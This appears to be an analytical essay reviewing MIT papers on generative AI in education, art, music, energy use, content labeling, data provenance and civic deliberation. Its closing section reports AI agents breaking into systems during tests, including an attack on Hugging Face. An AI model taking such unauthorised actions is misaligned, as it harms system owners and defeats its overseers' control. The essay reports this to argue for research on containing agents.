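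Resnick's students have tried to build the alternative. *Explorations in AI and Creative Learning* (Huang, 2025), a master's thesis that Resnick supervised, describes three AI tools for Scratch. One recommends projects that might inspire a child and shows how the recommendations work, another lets children create and modify projects by typing, and the third helps newcomers make a first project about something they care about. Huang tried the tools in workshops with young people. The natural next step would be to compare them with a good tutoring system.

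### The visual artists' argument

The art historian Caroline Jones, the artist Matthew Ritchie and Huma Gupta, who teaches in MIT's architecture department, similarly fear that art students may rely on a machine instead of their own visual imagination before they have found a style. They quote Resnick's aim of raising "creative, curious, caring, collaborative human beings". They argue more broadly that image generators threaten artists' ability to invent new forms.

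Jones and colleagues begin with the history of how artists respond to new technology. It first alarms them, and they criticize it, then adapt it and make new art with it. Jones and colleagues call this a technological shock. Their example from printing is the Engine in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a machine that produces new combinations of words when 36 pupils turn its cranks. Four scribes write down the results. Computer scientists sometimes cite the Engine as an early creative machine, but Jones and colleagues point out that Swift meant it to satirize a printing trade that churned out altered and plagiarized texts under a royal monopoly. They credit Swift and John Milton with helping to move the law toward copyright. The dates fit Milton better, since the act that shifted the right to copy from printers to authors dates from 1709, 17 years before Swift's book.

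In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography "art's mortal enemy". The American abolitionist Frederick Douglass saw that it gave ordinary people access to portraits, and used pictures of himself to counter racist caricatures. Photography also freed painters from having to record how things look, and many turned to abstraction. After the First World War, Dada artists such as Hannah Höch cut up printed photographs and rearranged them into scathing comments on the society that had produced them.

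Jones and colleagues think that this time may be different because image generators learn from existing images, most of which are photographic, realistic and Western, with labels in English. Results tend to look like photographs even when the user wants something abstract. The programs also blend their sources smoothly, producing what art historians call pastiche, a mixture of borrowed styles that have lost their original point. Jones and colleagues think much of it resembles bad Surrealism from the 1930s.

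The smoothness of generated images also hides bias. Nineteenth-century French painters produced exotic and erotic fantasies of the Middle East, and an online catalog for the image generator Midjourney now offers "Orientalism" as a style. A user who picks it gets the fantasy without learning who painted such pictures or why. The original sources become even harder to trace as generated images enter new training data. Correcting bias afterward can go badly wrong, as when Google had to pause its Gemini image generator after it produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis.

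Jones and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for a publicly owned image dataset with clear labels that scholars and communities can correct. They suggest an archive for the Library of Congress, more money for the national endowments for the arts and the humanities, and an identification system like the ISBNs on books to help enforce copyright. They also want artists to be able to inspect and modify the models and to opt out of training data. Other papers in the collection also discuss consent.

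### Does recombination rule out novelty?

The weakest step in the argument is the one from using old material to being unoriginal. Swift's Engine recombines fixed pieces and produces rubbish. But Höch's collage is also made from existing pieces, and Jones and colleagues regard it as a model of innovation. They also mention Max Ernst, who needed only scissors, glue and old encyclopedia engravings. Recombination alone therefore can't make an image generator unoriginal.

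Jones and colleagues respond that a collage leaves the edges of its pieces visible, so viewers can see that the pieces came from different places and think about why the artist put them together. An image generator removes those edges. This is a better objection, but it concerns how the software works, which designers could change. Jones and colleagues themselves ask for such a change, a digital version of "scissors and glue".

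An artist working with an image generator may be closer to Höch, who picked each photograph for a reason, than to Swift's pupils, who just turned the cranks. The filmmaker Steve Ascher told Jones that each image in a 12-minute film had taken about ten rounds of back-and-forth with the software. By contrast, Jones and colleagues' main illustration of pastiche is a publicity picture of a robot and a beaver by a fireplace, made with a prompt that included the word "Impressionism". Because whoever wrote the prompt asked for a familiar style, the picture is poor evidence of what the software could do for someone who didn't ask for one.

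The comparison with Swift's Engine is also flawed because the Engine shuffles ready-made pieces, whereas a neural network learns more general patterns. In a January 2026 paper listed by the MIT Media Lab, Nikhil Singh, Manuel Cherep and Pattie Maes report that music generators seem to have learned implicit theories of musical structure from statistics alone, and that their internal patterns can match traditional concepts such as chord progressions. A system that has learned how chords tend to follow one another can write a sequence that no one has played.

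Producing a new sequence is much less than inventing a new kind of music. Jones and colleagues are mainly concerned with movements and styles, and a machine could paint many new Impressionist pictures without inventing anything comparable to Impressionism. They may be right that the image generators of 2024 could not invent a movement or style. But their evidence is a set of examples and interviews, and Baudelaire was just as sure of photography's limits in 1859, some 60 years before Höch's collage.

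In the doctoral thesis *Bridging the Gap*, Singh (2025) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. The camera and the phonograph began as simple recording devices, and people gradually built tools around them for editing and invention. Singh also cites Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not "originate" anything, but that it might help people make discoveries by combining known truths in new ways. On this view, a machine that only recombines can still contribute to original work, as long as a person recognizes what is worth keeping.

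Most of these objections do not weaken the policy proposals. Better records of where images came from would be useful even if image generators turned out to be highly creative. Gupta and the other authors also say that adding more pictures from neglected regions is not enough. Early Iraqi photographers, for example, mostly belonged to an elite who could afford cameras, and they had their own prejudices about poor migrants from the countryside. Labels that explain who took a picture, and of whom, would help.

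Jones and colleagues expect one public system to "surpass and replace" the private ones and save energy, which is harder to believe because a public dataset would only add to the private ones unless companies gave theirs up. A single archive that also centralized copyright would need strong protection against political control, given Milton and Swift's objections to the crown's printing monopoly.

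### Machover and the "opera" in the title

The opera in the collection's title probably refers to the work of Tod Machover, a composer who leads the Opera of the Future group at the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, his winning proposal was called "AI for Musical Discovery". The abstract of the resulting paper contains nothing about opera, but Machover has written several operas. The group lists *VALIS* (1987), which used AI; an opera in which the audience took part; and an opera with robots. In *VALIS*, Machover also introduced hyperinstruments, which use computers to extend what a performer can express.

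In their paper for the collection, Singh and other members of the group argue that generative AI is most valuable in music when it helps people discover things they would not have found otherwise. They believe a machine needs a kind of musical common sense to do this, including an understanding of a piece's structure, its emotional effect and its social and cultural setting. They write that the techniques and datasets of the time did not provide it.

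In a second music paper, *Developing Symbiotic Virtuosity*, Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues (2024) propose building generative AI into musical instruments so that it responds in real time to what a musician plays. They tried this with the keyboardist Jordan Rudess in a concert at the Media Lab in April 2024. The paper also gives guidelines for showing an audience what the AI is doing, which is difficult when all they can see is someone at a keyboard.

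Machover's latest piece, the symphony *already and not yet*, applies the same principle to a full orchestra. The Boston Symphony Orchestra scheduled its premiere for October 22 to 24, 2026. According to Opera of the Future's *already and not yet* (2026), published before the premiere, an AI system built for the piece would create variations on individual players' solo lines in the second movement and draw the whole orchestra into a new kind of sound in the third. Machover also hoped to extend the sound into the hall, "if we can manage it".

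Music that AI generates without a performer may be less effective than listeners' stated preferences suggest. MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* describes a 2026 study in which 152 people heard calming or energizing tracks, half by human composers and half by the music generator Suno. Listeners often said they preferred the AI tracks, but the human tracks were better at producing the intended feeling. People were also often more moved when they believed a human had written the music, whether or not this was true. The company whose composers wrote the human tracks supported the research, helped design it and employs one of the two authors, so other researchers need to repeat the study. Background music for relaxation is also a narrow test.

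Machover's group treats AI as an instrument and judges it by what a musician can do with it. Jones and colleagues treat it as a cultural technology that shapes what millions of people see, whether or not artists use it, and they argue that its data and ownership therefore need reform. The two views overlap. Singh and the other musicians also found existing datasets inadequate, and Jones and colleagues admire artists who write their own code and assemble their own training sets. But Machover has a laboratory that can build an AI system for a single symphony, while most artists have to use commercial systems they can't inspect.

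## Risks and governance

### Why efficient AI can still use more electricity

Jones and colleagues also want someone to examine AI's downsides, including the strain on the electrical grid. Bashir, Donti and colleagues (2024) do so in another of the collection's papers, *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI*. They argue that better chips and software won't be enough to reduce AI's total energy use, and that companies and governments should weigh the benefits of each use of AI against its downsides.

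The argument depends on the rebound effect. When a company halves the electricity it needs to answer a question, each answer becomes cheaper, so the company can serve more people or build AI into more products. If use less than doubles, the company still saves electricity. If use more than doubles, total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 19th-century Britain. Bashir and colleagues say these effects are why efficiency gains have not reduced generative AI's overall energy use. They add that a third of the world's population is still offline, so demand could still grow a lot.

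Besides efficiency, Bashir and colleagues attribute growing demand to optimism about AI's benefits, the concentration of chips and data in a few rich companies, and weak regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for an accounting of AI systems' emissions but doesn't limit them. A company competing with rivals may build data centers whether or not its chips improve, in which case efficiency lowers its electricity bill but didn't cause the growth.

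### What the energy figures cover

Bashir and colleagues report that the world's data centers used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2010 and 204 TWh in 2018, while their capacity grew sixfold. Koomey (2020), a co-author of the underlying study, gives almost the same numbers in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Electricity use per unit of capacity therefore fell by more than 80%. Without that improvement, data centers would have needed about 1,160 TWh in 2018. Efficiency gains offset nearly all of the extra electricity that the added capacity would have required, a better record than the rebound argument might lead readers to expect.

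The paper's next figure is 460 TWh for 2022, more than twice the 2018 level. Bashir and colleagues describe it as the consumption of data centers, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) report it comes from, reprinted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), gives it as the total for data centers, cryptocurrencies and AI. The 2010 and 2018 figures are for data centers alone.

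The IEA also estimated that data centres, excluding cryptocurrencies, accounted for 1% to 1.3% of world electricity demand in 2022, according to *Data centres' energy demand is increasing finds IEA*, by Jonathan Spencer Jones (2024). With world demand at about 25,000 TWh, that is 250 to 325 TWh, which would put growth since 2018 at roughly 20% to 60% rather than 125%. This comparison is also uncertain because it combines estimates by different researchers. Bashir and colleagues note that estimates for 2018 range from about 200 TWh to more than 900 TWh.

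| Year | Electricity (TWh) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 194 | Data centers |
| 2018 | 204 | Data centers |
| 2022 | 460 | Data centers, cryptocurrencies and AI |
| 2022 | About 250 to 325 | Data centers without cryptocurrencies |
| 2025 | About 485 | Data centers |
| 2026 (forecast) | 620 to 1,050 | Data centers, cryptocurrencies and AI |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 400 to 800 | Data centers without cryptocurrencies |

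The forecast for 2026 has the same problem. Bashir and colleagues cite the IEA's range of 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a base case of just over 800. That range includes cryptocurrencies, so it looks much too high beside data centers' actual use in 2025, which Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) puts at about 485 TWh. The IEA's projection without cryptocurrencies was 1.5% to 3% of world demand, or very roughly 400 to 800 TWh, and 485 TWh is in the lower part of that range with a year to go.

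Mixing the scopes can also hide growth. Electricity consumption by data centers alone rose by at least half between 2022 and 2025 and may have nearly doubled, but comparing the 2025 figure with the 460 TWh for 2022 makes consumption look almost unchanged. The increase supports Bashir and colleagues' worry about rapid growth, although their comparison exaggerated how much had occurred by 2022.

Bashir and colleagues wrote that data center capacity under construction in North America had grown from 2,688 megawatts at the end of 2022 to 5,341 a year later. Zewe (2025), in *Explained*, a later MIT article on AI's environmental impact, introduced a different error by presenting these numbers as the power requirements of North America's data centers, as if they covered those already running. Running at 5,341 megawatts all year would use about 47 TWh, only a tenth of the 460 TWh that Zewe gives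 for the world, and far too little for the region where the largest cloud companies are based. Zewe also wrote "terawatts" instead of terawatt-hours, and cited only the top of the range for 2026.

### Weighing benefits against costs

Bashir and colleagues base their proposed evaluation on life cycle assessment, a method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Evaluators first choose a unit to compare, such as one answered question. They then describe what people did before AI, and collect data on the energy, water and materials used by both AI and the earlier practice.

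As an example, the paper compares an ordinary web search with asking an imaginary AI system called SearchAId. The comparison includes the resources used to answer the question, a share of the energy used to train the model, and the manufacture and disposal of the hardware. Evaluators could compare the quality of one answer from each system, or count how many attempts a person needs to get a good enough answer. They would also consider wider effects, such as lost jobs and competition for electricity.

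The second method gives a rule of thumb. According to S&P Global, the IEA estimated in 2024 that a typical Google search uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity and a ChatGPT request uses 2.9. At those rates, a ChatGPT answer saves electricity only if it replaces about ten or more searches. Zewe cites a ratio of five to one, which would lower the threshold to about five. Both ratios are now old, and neither accounts for the value of the answer or the user's time. For example, a doctor might reasonably use ten times the electricity to find the right drug interaction a minute sooner.

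This kind of evaluation would improve on the usual debate, in which one side counts only the benefits and the other only the harms. But it wouldn't necessarily reduce total energy use, because many new uses of AI could each pass and together overload the grid. Bashir and colleagues list rebound among the wider effects to count, but evaluators would have to predict how much a cheaper service will increase demand, which is the hardest part. A limit on emissions or a price on carbon would act on the total directly. The paper's more practical proposal is to require companies to disclose their energy data, since neither approach works well without it.

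### Two purposes for a label

The collection also addresses disclosure in a paper on labeling AI-generated images, video and audio. Its policy-brief version, *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), argues that policymakers and platforms need to decide what a label is for before they design it. They might want a process label, which tells viewers how something was made, or an impact label, which warns them that it may mislead.

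Suppose someone uses AI to remove strangers from the background of a family photo, and someone else posts a genuine photo with a false caption. A process label, which describes how an image was made, belongs only on the family photo. A warning belongs only on the photo with the false caption, because the family photo doesn't deceive anyone in a way that matters. If a platform uses "AI-generated" as its warning, it casts suspicion on the harmless photo and leaves the deceptive one unmarked.

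The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. Members of the team asked people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China how well nine terms described 20 kinds of content. People most consistently linked "AI-generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading, and linked "manipulated" with deception, whether or not AI was involved. Yet they said that either type of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened. A label meant only to describe how content was made can therefore reduce belief in accurate content.

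In 2023 there was little direct evidence on how labels affect people who see AI-generated media. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues were already collecting some, which they published in 2025 as *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In two experiments, they showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The first, in October 2023, randomly assigned 3,223 people to see the post with no label or with one of four: "AI-generated", "artificial", "manipulated" or "false". The second, that December, had 4,356 participants and tested a description of how the image was made and a warning that it could mislead people, both separately and together.

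Participants first rated how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claims. Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief less (0.14) than "manipulated" (0.27). In the second, a label with both the AI disclosure and the warning reduced belief by 0.34.

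Labels had less influence on what people planned to do. On average they slightly reduced the intention to share, but "AI-generated" on its own had no clear effect on whether people intended to share, like or comment in either experiment. That is a good result for a label meant to inform people without discouraging them from sharing harmless art, but not for one meant to stop a hoax.

The effects may be smaller on a real platform. Each participant saw only one post, and some still said they had missed the label at first. Every image was misleading, so the experiments can't show how much a label would reduce belief in accurate content. The public was also less familiar with generative AI in 2023 than it is now.

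Labeling AI-written arguments may not make them less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

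The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval -1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely that the label removed even a fifth of the persuasive effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they planned to share it. About 95% of those who saw the label believed it, so they hadn't simply ignored it.

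The two studies are compatible. A photo works as evidence because viewers assume a camera recorded something, and the label removes that assumption. The strength of an argument for paying athletes depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors in the messages, and calling the AI an expert may have made it more credible. The result for messages counts against using labels as a general defense against AI propaganda, but it doesn't show how a label would affect a false or emotional message.

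The technology think tank ITIF argues in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) that mandatory labeling, particularly through watermarks, is neither reasonable nor effective, and notes that most AI output is harmless. ITIF wants policymakers to build trust in digital content as a whole. Wittenberg and colleagues' work supports much of this argument. People who set out to deceive won't disclose that they used AI, detection software makes mistakes, and unlabeled fakes may seem more authentic once viewers expect fakes to be labeled.

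These are good reasons not to require a visible warning on everything made with AI, but they are weaker objections to a rule for the companies that make the tools. Those companies can have their tools attach a cryptographically signed record of origin to each file they create. The record is useful only if many companies adopt the same standard, which Wittenberg and colleagues suggest governments could require. Platforms could then keep visible warnings for misleading content, whether or not it was made with AI. A determined forger would still find software that leaves no record, so the rule would do more to help honest publishers prove what is genuine than to expose fakes. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* sensibly requests that platforms share data on how their labels affect audiences, which would show whether the survey results hold in practice.

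### Data records and public deliberation

In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) also want AI developers to document the provenance of their training data, meaning where it came from, who has owned it and what its creators allow. They cite LAION-5B, a popular image dataset that was withdrawn after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Fixing such problems late is difficult because developers can't reliably remove data from a trained model. Existing tools each handle part of the job. Signed records can confirm a file's source but don't cover privacy or bias, and AI companies can easily ignore a website's request to stay away. In a policy brief, *How to Fix Data Authenticity, Data Consent & Data Provenance for AI* (2024), the team proposes a single searchable standard to combine these functions.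 A company that documents its data also gives potential plaintiffs evidence, so the paper suggests some legal protection for companies that disclose. This may be necessary, but it could also leave artists with proof that a company used their work and no way to get paid for it. The consent problem soon got worse. *Consent in crisis*, a follow-up by the same team, found that in a single year, 2023 to 2024, websites fully closed off more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a large collection of web text. Those restrictions also affect academic researchers, who are less likely than large companies to be able to pay for access.

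In their paper, Tsai and colleagues say that online platforms using AI to help citizens discuss policy should preserve users' autonomy, encourage mutual respect, treat people fairly and strengthen their capacity for active citizenship. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that several of them later helped build. Participants can comment, vote on one another's ideas, see how opinion is distributed and answer questions from an AI that prompts them to reflect on their views. Washington, D.C., began using it in July 2025 to ask, "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" The city's technology chief told StateScoop that it surfaces a representative range of views instead of amplifying the loudest (*Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*). But people choose whether to take part,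 and the site doesn't check that they live in the city, so even a representative range of comments may not reflect residents' views. The question is also more about how much to support AI than whether to restrict it. Pei and colleagues complain that most tools of this kind go into use without a full evaluation of their effects. Their platform needs one too, ideally one that compares it with an ordinary survey or public meeting and tracks whether officials change any decisions.

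### Present harms and catastrophic risks

These four papers treat AI risks as present problems in particular areas, such as electricity, misinformation, copyright and political debate. They mainly propose common standards, more disclosure and a larger role for the people affected. They differ in how much they would require of companies, but all assume that people can steer the technology once they have better information and a say in decisions.

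Judging by the titles, none of the 43 funded proposals is mainly about humans losing control of AI or about AI causing human extinction, though the project on robust and reliable systems is fairly close to these topics. Individual papers may discuss these risks, but where the subject comes up, the treatment is brief. Jones and colleagues call the extinction warnings hyperbolic and leave aside the calls to stop AI. Bashir and colleagues dismiss a halt as "impractical", citing the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, although that letter asked only for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

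There was a reasonable case in 2023 for focusing on existing harms rather than catastrophic risk. MIT had asked for roadmaps and policy recommendations in ten pages, and teams had only a few months to write them. In that time, researchers can measure a data center's electricity use or test a label on several thousand people, but they can't run a comparable experiment on human extinction. The harms in these papers were already affecting people, and governments had familiar ways to deal with them. MIT also had good reason to use its experts on energy, media and labor, especially when other groups were already working on catastrophic risk.

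However, a harm that is hard to study can still be the most important one, particularly if it can't be reversed. Dismissing the warnings as hyperbole doesn't answer the argument behind them: systems more capable than people might pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The collection's remedies would do little about that. Labeling machine-made pictures, for example, can't stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI agents did this in July 2026, when they attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four break-ins by the company's own models.

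Those incidents weaken the claim that loss of control is too speculative for practical research, though they are far less serious than extinction. Investigators can now examine what agents did, why they did it and which safeguards failed. A ten-page paper on how to test and contain autonomous agents would have fit MIT's call well and would probably be among the most useful in the collection today.
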